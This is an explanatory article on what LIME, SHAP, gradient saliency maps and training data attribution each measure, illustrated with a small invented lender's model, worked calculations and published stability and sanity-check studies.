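# What LIME, SHAP and saliency maps cannot show about the influence of training data

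## Three questions about a model's output

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are methods for explaining a single output of a machine learning model. Each takes one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and scores each part of it by how much that part seems to drive the output. Training data attribution methods instead score the examples the model learned from. Both kinds of method are post-hoc, meaning they explain an output after training and without changing the model. But they answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

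### What training does

A model of this sort is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and training sets those numbers. The developer collects examples, each consisting of an input and a label, which is the right answer for that input. For a lender, the input is what a past customer put on the application form and the label is whether that customer repaid. The parts of an input that the model reads, such as an income figure, a word or a pixel, are its features. A program then searches for the parameters that bring the model's outputs on the examples as close as possible to the labels. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, write the search in the standard form:

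θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, N is the number of examples, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ (the loss) measures how far an output is from its label. The chosen parameters θ̂ are those with the lowest average loss. Every example is included in the sum, so each one helps determine θ̂.

An invented lender illustrates this with numbers small enough to check by hand. The lender has records of 240 past customers, and its model's only feature is whether the applicant has been in their current job for at least a year. The model has two parameters, a default rate for newcomers to a job and a default rate for everyone else. Of the 40 newcomers in the records, 10 defaulted, and of the other 200 customers, 16 did. A default counts as 1, a repayment as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Setting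 the newcomers' parameter to 50% gives an average loss of 0.25 on their records, while 25% gives 0.1875, the lowest possible. Training therefore sets the parameter to 25% for newcomers and, by the same calculation, 8% for everyone else.

A woman who has been in her job for eight months now applies. The model outputs 25%, and the lender turns down anyone above 20%, so it refuses her. At this stage, which engineers call inference, the parameters stay as they were at the end of training, and the lender could delete the 240 records without changing the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between training and use for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which process billions or trillions of examples in the first stage of training and draw on what they have learned when somebody uses them.

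Real lending models are much larger. Upstart, an American company whose models assess applications for more than 100 banks and credit unions, had 23 variables in its personal loan model at the end of 2014 and over 2,500 ten years later. By then it had trained the model on nearly 82 million repayment events. The total passed 100 million at the end of 2025, according to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, and the records now include people who applied to the company but borrowed elsewhere. Explanation methods exist because nobody can find the reason for a refusal by inspecting a model of that size.

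### One refusal, three questions

The woman asks the lender why it turned her down. Her question could mean any of these:

1. Which parts of this application mattered?
2. Which past customers' records made the model treat it so?
3. What did those records teach the model?

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, known collectively as feature attribution methods, address the question about the application. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as showing how the components of one instance, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, relate to the model's prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*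 (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), likewise assigns each feature an importance value for one particular prediction. For images, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a given picture by their influence on the score that a trained network gives to a class, such as "dog". A saliency map shows each pixel's influence as a heat map.

Training data attribution addresses the question about the records. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, note that earlier methods such as LIME treat the model as fixed and explain how it leads to a given prediction. Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model itself came from, so they traced the prediction back to the training data, from which the model's parameters derive. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric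 AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise distinguish feature attribution, which is applied when the model is used and leaves its parameters unchanged, from data attribution, which goes back to training. They also stress that the two share many techniques, which is one source of confusion. For instance, Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, can divide an output among the features of an application or, with similar arithmetic, among the customers in the records.

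SHAP can also be misunderstood because its calculation often uses the training records. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP has to replace any feature it treats as absent, commonly with values drawn from past records. The records of past customers supply typical incomes or job lengths for this step, but SHAP does not calculate what the model would have become if it had been trained without them.

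Neither feature attribution nor training data attribution establishes what a model learned from its training examples. Bacha and George use a picture of a zebra to illustrate this. A feature attribution may highlight the stripes without indicating whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in its training images. Training data attribution may identify one training image, but not which region of it mattered. Even with both results, one must still infer that the model connects the stripes in this picture with some part of that training image.

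### What it means for something to have mattered

In this literature, a thing "mattered" to an output if the output would have been different had the thing been different or absent. This counterfactual sense applies to all three questions, but the thing changed is different in each. The small lender's model is simple enough to work out each case exactly.

| What changes | Parameters (newcomers, others) | Output for the applicant |
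|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25%, 8% | 25% |
| Her form: three years in the job | 25%, 8% | 8% |
| Her form: a higher income | 25%, 8% | 25% |
| The records: delete one newcomer who defaulted | 23.1%, 8% | 23.1% |
| The records: delete one newcomer who repaid | 25.6%, 8% | 25.6% |
| The records: delete one long-serving customer who repaid | 25%, 8.04% | 25% |
| The records: rewrite the ten newcomers who defaulted as long-serving | 0%, 12.4% | 0% |
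| The records: give the same ten a higher income | 25%, 8% | 25% |

Changing an entry on the form does not change the model's parameters. Her eight months in the job strongly affected the output. Her income had no effect because this model does not read it, even though the form asks for it. These statements about the model mean that a different entry on the form would have produced a different output. They do not imply that staying longer in the job would make her more likely to repay.

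Deleting a record leaves the form unchanged but requires training the model again on the remaining 239 records. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states the question as what happens to the prediction for this input if one sample is left out of the training set. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect. It can be positive or negative, as the two newcomers in the table show, and it need not depend on how closely the record resembles the applicant's. The long-serving customer in the sixth row might share the applicant's age, income and street, and the lender might well produce his file as a "similar case", yet the output is the same without his record.

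"Without this record" is still not a complete instruction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a claim about a record's influence has no fixed meaning until one has specified the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the record, and the process that turns changed data into a changed model. They write the influence of record k on the output for a query q as

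I(q, k) = E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)]

where B is the measured behaviour, θ the actual parameters and θ′ the parameters that the changed data would have produced. The E stands for an average over whatever randomness training involves; the small lender's training involves none. For the defaulting newcomer in the table, B is the predicted default rate, the change is deletion, and the process is training afresh. Her influence comes to minus 1.9 percentage points. Entering her record twice instead of deleting it would raise the rate by 1.8 points. And if B is the lender's decision, deletion has no effect whatever, because 23.1% still lies above the 20% limit. All three figures are correct, and each answers a question that someone might have meant by asking whether her record mattered.

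The last two rows of the table concern what the model learned from the records. Both keep all 240 customers but change one entry in some of their files. Koh and Liang also consider this kind of change, asking how a model's predictions would differ if the values of a training example were slightly different. Changing the length of employment in ten files removes the applicant's predicted risk altogether, while changing the incomes in those files has no effect. The prediction therefore depends on the length of employment in those files and not on the income, which a list of the ten names would not show.

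Suppose also that all ten had just started at the same factory when it closed. The model never read the employer's name. It learned a rule about newcomers in general from the closure of one firm, and now applies it to a woman who works in a hospital. But anyone who read the ten files would notice the shared employer and might conclude that the model had learned to avoid people who work there. Statisticians call a pattern like the rule about newcomers a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in the training data but fails where the model is used. Finding it requires the list of influential records, the trait in them that made the difference, and some account of how the model applies that trait to people who are not on the list. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a paper about choosing data for large language models, treats this last step as the main purpose of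 attribution. It argues that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the ones to train it on next, and that attribution is valuable for showing why they had their influence.

### Who asks about the records

Engineers were among the first to want to identify influential records, because this helps them find errors in the training data. If a clerk entered a repaid loan as a default, the error is in that data, and examining the refused application will not reveal it. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) lists mislabelled examples among the things that accurate attribution can expose, along with poisoned ones, which somebody has planted to corrupt the model. An engineer can act on even a rough ranking, because checking the top hundred records by hand takes little effort.

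An auditor who suspects a model of bias may want to trace the bias to particular samples, a use that Zhang and colleagues foresee for regulators. The auditor needs to specify whether the question is about one decision or the whole model. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local data attribution, which concerns a trained model's behaviour on a single input, from data valuation, which concerns what a record contributes to overall performance. A record could contribute nothing to overall performance and still have changed one applicant's score.

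Rights holders are more likely to ask about a generated picture or paragraph than about a credit score. A photographer, for example, may want to know whether her work influenced a generated image and whether somebody owes her money for it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the developer has the model and the details of its training, while data providers seeking compensation typically have neither. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which offers an attribution method for image generators, warns that attribution scores do not by themselves establish copying or a right to payment.

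Refused applicants may also want an explanation. Koh and Liang mention explaining actions to the people they affect as one reason to study predictions, and the woman with eight months in her job has an obvious interest in learning that her 25% is based on ten workers from a closed factory. In other refusals, no model was involved. On Upstart's platform, lenders' fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score, screen applications before they reach the model and account for most refusals. An applicant refused at that stage needs to be told the rule.

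## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods compute their scores

Feature attribution methods calculate their scores from a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. Some run the model on altered copies of an input and compare the outputs. Others use calculus to work out how the output responds to each feature. In both cases the user has to choose some settings, and the settings can change which feature comes out on top. A very small model is enough to show this. Suppose a model multiplies its two features,

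f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. How much did each feature matter?

### Plain gradients

The gradient of a model at a given input lists one slope for each feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. For example, if a model outputs the product x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), raising x₁ to 2.01 raises the output by 0.03, while raising x₂ to 3.01 raises it by 0.02. The gradient is therefore (3, 2), and x₁ ranks first.

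Simonyan and colleagues used such slopes as the pixel scores in their saliency maps. Software for neural networks already computes gradients during training, so making a map takes little more computation than running the network once. The maps located objects well enough for the researchers to use them as a starting point for cutting the object out of the picture, without training a separate model to do so.

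Plain gradients require almost no choices from the user, but they depend on the features' units. Converting x₁ from metres to centimetres, for example, lowers its slope from 3 to 0.03, so x₂ ranks first even though the model's outputs are the same. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value removes this problem. For the product x₁x₂, the resulting scores are (6, 6), which add up to twice the output.

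A slope also describes the model only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives the model's only feature a score of zero. Models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, have this problem at nearly every input because their outputs change in steps.

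### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for models that one can run but not look inside. It replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear formula short enough to read. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?* The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, patches of an image or ranges of a number.
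2. Make altered copies z of the input and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the input: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Find the linear formula g that comes closest to the model's outputs on the copies, with close copies counting most.

In symbols, the last step is

minimise over g: Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

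where z′ records which parts of the input the copy keeps, and Ω is a penalty for formulas with too many terms. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a spam filter that gave the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. LIME deleted words from the comment at random. In the variants Molnar lists, the probability stayed at 99% whenever "channel!" remained and fell to 17% whenever it was missing, so LIME gave "channel!" a large positive score. For a harmless comment in the same data, no deletion changed the prediction, and every score was zero.

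With numerical features, LIME can sample close to the input and fit the formula to the numbers themselves. Four copies are enough for the product:

| Copy | Output |
|---|---|
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.51 |
| (2.1, 2.9) | 6.09 |
| (1.9, 3.1) | 5.89 |
| (1.9, 2.9) | 5.51 |

The copies with the larger x₁ average 6.30 and those with the smaller x₁ average 5.70, a difference of 0.60 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 3. The same calculation for x₂ gives 2, so LIME reproduces the gradient, (3, 2). *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that LIME for continuous features gives, on average, the same scores as SmoothGrad, as long as both draw their copies from the same bell curve. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly disturbed copies of the input.

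For tables, the standard LIME software instead makes 5,000 copies by default, using the means and spreads of the training data, and cuts each numerical feature into quartiles, four ranges with equal shares of the data, according to the LIME documentation. Each score then applies to a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 42,000". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, with a wide neighbourhood, a feature's score converges to the average output for copies in the same range as the input, minus the average output for copies in the other ranges. This is easy to explain to an applicant, but two applicants who fall into the same ranges get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, and a small pay rise that moves one of them into another range can change her explanation completely.

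Spreading the copies over the whole data makes it more likely that some get a different prediction, which gives LIME something to fit. It also makes the scores depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose the training data for the product model centre on (4, 1), the copies scatter symmetrically around that centre, and the user has switched off the ranges. A very narrow neighbourhood still gives (3, 2), but a very wide one gives (1, 4), the gradient at the centre of the data, which reverses the ranking. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that a narrow neighbourhood with the ranges switched on makes relevant features disappear from the explanation, because only copies in the same ranges as the input carry any weight and the fit is therefore a constant.

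LIME's software sets the default kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no justification for the 0.75 and no good general way to choose a width. He advises trying several and checking whether the explanations make sense. This is risky for an auditor, who may favor the explanation they expected. It is safer to report the scores at several widths, along with the R² (a measure of fit) the software returns for each.

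The other choices are easier. Using more copies reduces random variation between runs, and Garreau and von Luxburg recommend taking as many as possible, but more copies won't correct a badly chosen width. Listing fewer features makes an explanation easier to read, but it usually fits the model less well. The division into parts also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

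### SHAP

SHAP treats the features as players who produce the output together. Features join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and its score is the average credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), writes this as

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ over orders r of [v(Bᵣ ∪ {i}) − v(Bᵣ)]

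where M is the number of features, Bᵣ is the set of features that come before i in order r, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have joined. The features that have not joined still need some value, and the baseline supplies it. For the product there are just two orders:

| Baseline | Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ joins first | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ joins first | 6 | 0 |
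| (0, 0) | Average | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | x₁ joins first | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | x₂ joins first | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Average | 2 | 3 |

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, which is 6 − 0 in one case and 6 − 1 in the other. This is SHAP's most useful property for anyone who has to explain a model's whole output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age might account for 2 percentage points of the difference, blood pressure for 4, and current medication for −1.

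Lundberg and Lee also proved that these scores are the only ones of their additive form with three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof assumes that a way of filling in absent features has already been chosen. Both (3, 3) and (2, 3) have all three properties, so the theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use.

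That choice depends on what the user wants to compare the input with. In practice the baseline is usually a set of rows, called background data, and SHAP averages over them. The small lender's model outputs 25% for newcomers to a job and 8% for everyone else. Against all 240 past customers, whose average output is 10.8%, the applicant's eight months in her job account for 14.2 percentage points. Against the 200 long-serving customers they account for 17 points, and against the 40 other newcomers they account for none. All three figures are correct. If she asks why her risk is above average, the full set is the natural background. If she asks why the lender refused her and accepted others, the accepted customers are a better one. ModelOriented, which publishes SHAP software for the language R, points out that a single row is enough when the inputs have an obvious "off" value, such as the blank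 background of a scanned digit.

Computing time also limits the size of the background, because SHAP runs the model on every background row for each combination of features. ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP* manual describes 50 to 500 rows as typical. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the data by clusters. Summarising can change the scores. With (0, 0) and (1, 1) as background rows, the scores for the product are (2.5, 3), but with their average, (0.5, 0.5), as the only row, they are about (2.6, 3.1). The average is sure to give the same scores as the separate rows only when the model is linear.

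Users must also decide whether the filled-in values should be consistent with the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, which would account for the links between features, but then assume that the features are independent to simplify the calculation. Most software does the same, so it may give a 20-year-old applicant another customer's 25 years in the job. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) object to the use of such invented inputs in LIME and the usual form of SHAP, because the inputs do not come from the population the model was trained to handle. They grant that these methods describe the model's behaviour over all possible inputs, but see little practical use in that.

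The alternative can give points to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the applicant has a low income, as did 60 of the lender's 240 customers, and that 30 of those 60 were newcomers. If SHAP fills in job length from customers with similar incomes, income receives 2.8 of the 14.2 points because a low income makes a short time in the job more likely, even though the lender's model never uses income. The cruder method is therefore better for finding out which entries a model uses, despite its odd combinations. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) found that, for models that tell people with a history of heart attack from people without one, both LIME and SHAP scores depended heavily on correlations between features and on the type of model.

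An exact calculation needs an output for every combination of present and absent features. For the 23 variables that Upstart's model had in 2014, that is about 8.4 million combinations, and for 2,500 variables it is out of the question. One remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear formula to a sample of combinations, just as LIME does, but gives a combination with k of the M features present the weight

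π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of M. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a combination with one or three features present and 1/8 for a combination with two. LIME's weights simply fall as more features go missing. For k = 0 and k = M the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input, so that the scores add up. LIME has no such guarantee. An equally weighted fit to the four on-and-off combinations of the product, with zero as "off", predicts 4.5 for the input instead of 6. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly treats KernelSHAP as one of several methods that approximate a model locally, each with its own way of altering inputs and weighting them.

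In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders did to reach the same accuracy. By default, the software takes 2,048 samples plus two for each feature, or 7,048 for a model with 2,500 features. More samples make the scores less variable. Since version 0.47, the default settings have also limited each explanation to ten features, so a feature may score zero simply because it was not one of the ten.

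### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by adding up slopes along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the product with baseline (0, 0), the slope for x₁ rises evenly from 0 to 3 along this line. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The score of x₂ is also 3. With baseline (1, 1), the scores are (2, 3). Like SHAP's, the scores always add up to the change in output from baseline to input.

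Integrated gradients and SHAP agree on the product but not in general. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from baseline to input. SHAP gives each feature one half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They also presented theorems stating that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to these theorems, and gives four revised sets of conditions.

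In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. For the product, 20 steps give 3.15 for each feature and 300 steps give 3.01. The user can check whether the scores add up to the change in output, and needs more steps if they don't.

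Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image. An image of random noise would also qualify, but they found that a black one can give cleaner pictures of edges. With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black in the input, such as one in a zebra's black stripe, has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0 and therefore scores zero, however the network uses it.

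Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers contains a set of coarse grids Aᵏ, each showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) weights each grid by the average slope αₖ of the class score y with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part:

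map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The user chooses the class and can also choose a different layer. Earlier layers have finer grids but detect simpler patterns. The result is a blurry patch, rather than scattered pixels, over the region that raised the score for a class such as "dog". The user can combine it with a pixel-level map for more detail. The method also works for networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

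### Why the rankings differ

All of the following scores are correct for the same model and the same input.

| Method | Scores for (x₁, x₂) | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 2) | Change in output per small change in the feature |
| LIME, sampling close to the input | (3, 2) | The same, averaged over a neighbourhood |
| SHAP or integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 3) | Share of the rise in output from 0 to 6 |
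| SHAP or integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | (2, 3) | Share of the rise in output from 1 to 6 |

The gradient ranks x₁ first because a small increase in x₁ has the larger effect. With baseline (1, 1), SHAP ranks x₂ first because x₂ is 2 away from its baseline value and x₁ is only 1 away. Finding which small change would alter an output requires a slope, which the gradient gives. Explaining the gap between one applicant and the rest requires dividing that gap among the features, as SHAP does. A disagreement between two methods therefore does not prove that either has failed. Checking whether a score is faithful to the model requires separate tests.

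Reporting only that "SHAP ranked income first" is incomplete for the same reason. Readers also need the baseline to interpret the ranking, and for LIME they need the sampling scheme and the kernel width.

### Access and cost

LIME and KernelSHAP only require running the model, so they work on any type of model, and an outside auditor can use them on a lender's model without seeing its parameters. Gradient methods are fast, but they require access to the inside of the model and an output that varies smoothly.

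LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the amount of training data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. An image network took about ten minutes. SHAP can be slower. InterpretML's software guide *Shapley Additive Explanations* shows a warning about slow running with a background of only 455 rows, and Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest LIME as the more efficient choice for large data with many features. None of these methods requires retraining the model, which is a large part of their appeal.

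### What the training data are for

Users commonly give both LIME and SHAP the training data, but LIME takes from it only the boundaries of the ranges and the typical values within them. Labels are optional for LIME, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that the data need not be the set that trained the model. Users can also enter the boundaries, means and variances by hand. SHAP uses only the feature values of its background rows, not their labels.

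The lender's records show that this has little to do with training. The middle column below gives the applicant's SHAP score for job length when one record is missing from the background and the model stays the same. The right-hand column gives the model's output for her after retraining without that record.

| Missing record | SHAP score (points) | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.17 | 25% |
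| A newcomer who defaulted | 14.23 | 23.1% |
| A newcomer who repaid | 14.23 | 25.6% |
| A long-serving customer who repaid | 14.15 | 25% |

Swapping one newcomer for the other in the background data would not change the SHAP score, because SHAP uses the fact that they were new to their jobs but not whether they repaid. In training, though, they pulled the applicant's predicted risk in opposite directions. The long-serving customer's record slightly changes the SHAP score but had no effect on the output the applicant received.

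An older form of the Shapley calculation, which Lundberg and Lee describe as Shapley regression values, does involve retraining. It trains a separate model on every subset of the features and compares the models' predictions. With 23 variables, each of the about 8.4 million combinations would need its own model. But even this method only removes columns of the table, such as everyone's income, and leaves every customer in.

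## Testing whether the scores describe the model

No one has a list of correct feature scores to check against. A lender uses SHAP because it does not know how much each entry on a form contributed to a refusal. It can still test whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the model does, by changing something whose effect on the scores it can predict. The first step is to rerun the method without changing anything, because a shift in the scores means little until the lender knows how much they vary by chance.

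### Repeating the explanation

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so running either one twice on the same input and model can produce different scores. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most common criticism of LIME. Fixing the software's random seed makes the output repeatable, but the applicant still gets only one of many possible sets of scores.

The small lender's applicant is a mild example of this effect. Her eight months in the job score 14.2 percentage points when all 240 past customers are the background. If the lender instead draws 100 of those customers at random, the number of newcomers among them varies, and about 70% of draws give a score between 13.8 and 14.6. This noise cannot change the ranking of features because the lender's model uses only one.

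In larger models, SHAP can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs on a single confident refusal by a model trained on German Credit, a standard set of about 1,000 loan applications. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. An adviser using these rankings to tell the applicant what to change would have given different advice depending on the run.

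Hwang and colleagues explained cases from four data sets five times each, using a fresh background of 100 rows each time. The explanations were often unstable, even where the model was confident. The usual measure, the distance between two lists of scores, can miss this instability because features with similar scores can swap ranks after small changes in their scores. Comparing the top three features from each run directly reveals the problem.

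Others have found SHAP much steadier. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets. This gave every feature a distribution of 50 scores. For two features with distributions p and q, they measured the overlap as

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

If d is 1, the scores of the two features never overlap and their order is certain. If d is 0, nobody can tell which feature matters more. A user can trust the ranking only as far down as d stays above a chosen threshold. On two of the data sets, SHAP gave almost the same scores in every run. On heart disease data, with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the trustworthy part of SHAP's ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% of patients, while LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's for 36%.

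Differences in the background data probably explain much of the conflict. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background data for each run, whereas Conti and colleagues kept the same set. A user who changes the seed but keeps the same background rows may therefore underestimate how much the scores vary. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, summarising the background by clusters made SHAP scores steadier, but they could then differ sharply from scores computed with the full data.

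Repeating the runs is practical for a handful of cases. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient it explained. Repetition is harder for a whole portfolio, because one SHAP run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) summarises the runs with the average rank correlation over all pairs, which is 1 if the order of the features never changes. How often each feature reached the top three is more useful to an applicant. The report should list features that keep swapping places as tied.

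Steady scores can still be wrong, and they may be steady for only one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Each ranking was right about its own model. That is enough to explain one model's decision, but a researcher who wants to know which measurement predicts cancer should not rely on a single training run.

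### Changing the data's format

Companies often store numbers in a coarser form than they collected them, such as an age band instead of an age. Engineers choose these forms for reasons unrelated to explanation and seldom record the choice next to the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures how this affects SHAP and LIME scores for a random forest that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

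Patel trained the model once and used it unchanged throughout. Before each person's data reached the model, a filter replaced their age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, which either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, for example, the filter changed every age under about 41 to 29.2. Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, and first measured the noise by repeating the explanations with the ages unchanged. SHAP's score for age typically moved by 0.03 percentage points between repeats. LIME was about five times as noisy, relative to the total size of its scores.

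| Age bands | Predictions that flipped | Typical change in SHAP score for age (percentage points) | People with a large SHAP change and no flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 2.15 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.33 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.12 | 52% |
| 3, equally full | 1.7% | 0.62 | 90% |
| 5, equally full | 3.3% | 0.36 | 85% |
| 10, equally full | 0.8% | 0.09 | 45% |

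A change in a SHAP score counts as large here if it exceeds 95% of the changes that SHAP's own noise produced. In five of the six conditions, more than half the people had a large change in their SHAP score while their prediction stayed the same. But SHAP's noise was tiny, so a large change could still be just a tenth of a percentage point. Only the coarsest binning changed the scores enough to matter to most readers. The rankings hardly changed in any condition, and the top three features were typically the same. Binning is therefore a problem mainly for someone who quotes the numbers, for instance to argue that age mattered "a little".

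LIME's scores moved by more than its noise only with three bands. LIME's greater noise may hide the effect, so this result does not show that LIME is the more robust method. Its median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout and so gave no warning. Patel had to switch off LIME's default ranges because they would have binned the ages even in the control condition.

Patel proves that binning the data is exactly equivalent to giving KernelSHAP a person with a different age and a background with different ages. The SHAP result is therefore not a failure of SHAP, because the model received a different input, and its predicted probabilities changed slightly even where the prediction did not flip. The lender could see a much larger change. If its software rounded job lengths to the nearest year, eight months would become one year, the model would output 8%, and the score for job length should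 change.

The experiment covers one feature of one data set and one type of model, so its percentages will not carry over to a bank, but a bank can still use the check. A user can run the explanation on the data in each format that the company uses and compare the change in the scores with the noise. If the change is larger, the report should state the format along with the baseline. Auditors should control this step themselves, since a dishonest developer can produce explanations that hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race.

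### Scrambling the model

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so an explanation of the randomized network should look quite different from an explanation of the original network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomizing the layers of image networks one after another, from the output back to the input, and comparing each new saliency map with the original map.

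They also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed, although it works back through the network in the same way as plain gradients, except that it discards negative slopes. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail, failed too. Both methods' maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers reset. Such a failure is dangerous because the map looks convincing. A simple edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, produced images strikingly similar to those of Guided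 Backprop.

In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had reset many of the network's layers to random weights. But the signs of the scores had changed at random, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. With a black baseline, the method in effect multiplies the image by the network's gradients, so random gradients change the signs but preserve the outline. A user who looks only at the map's brightness will therefore miss the change.

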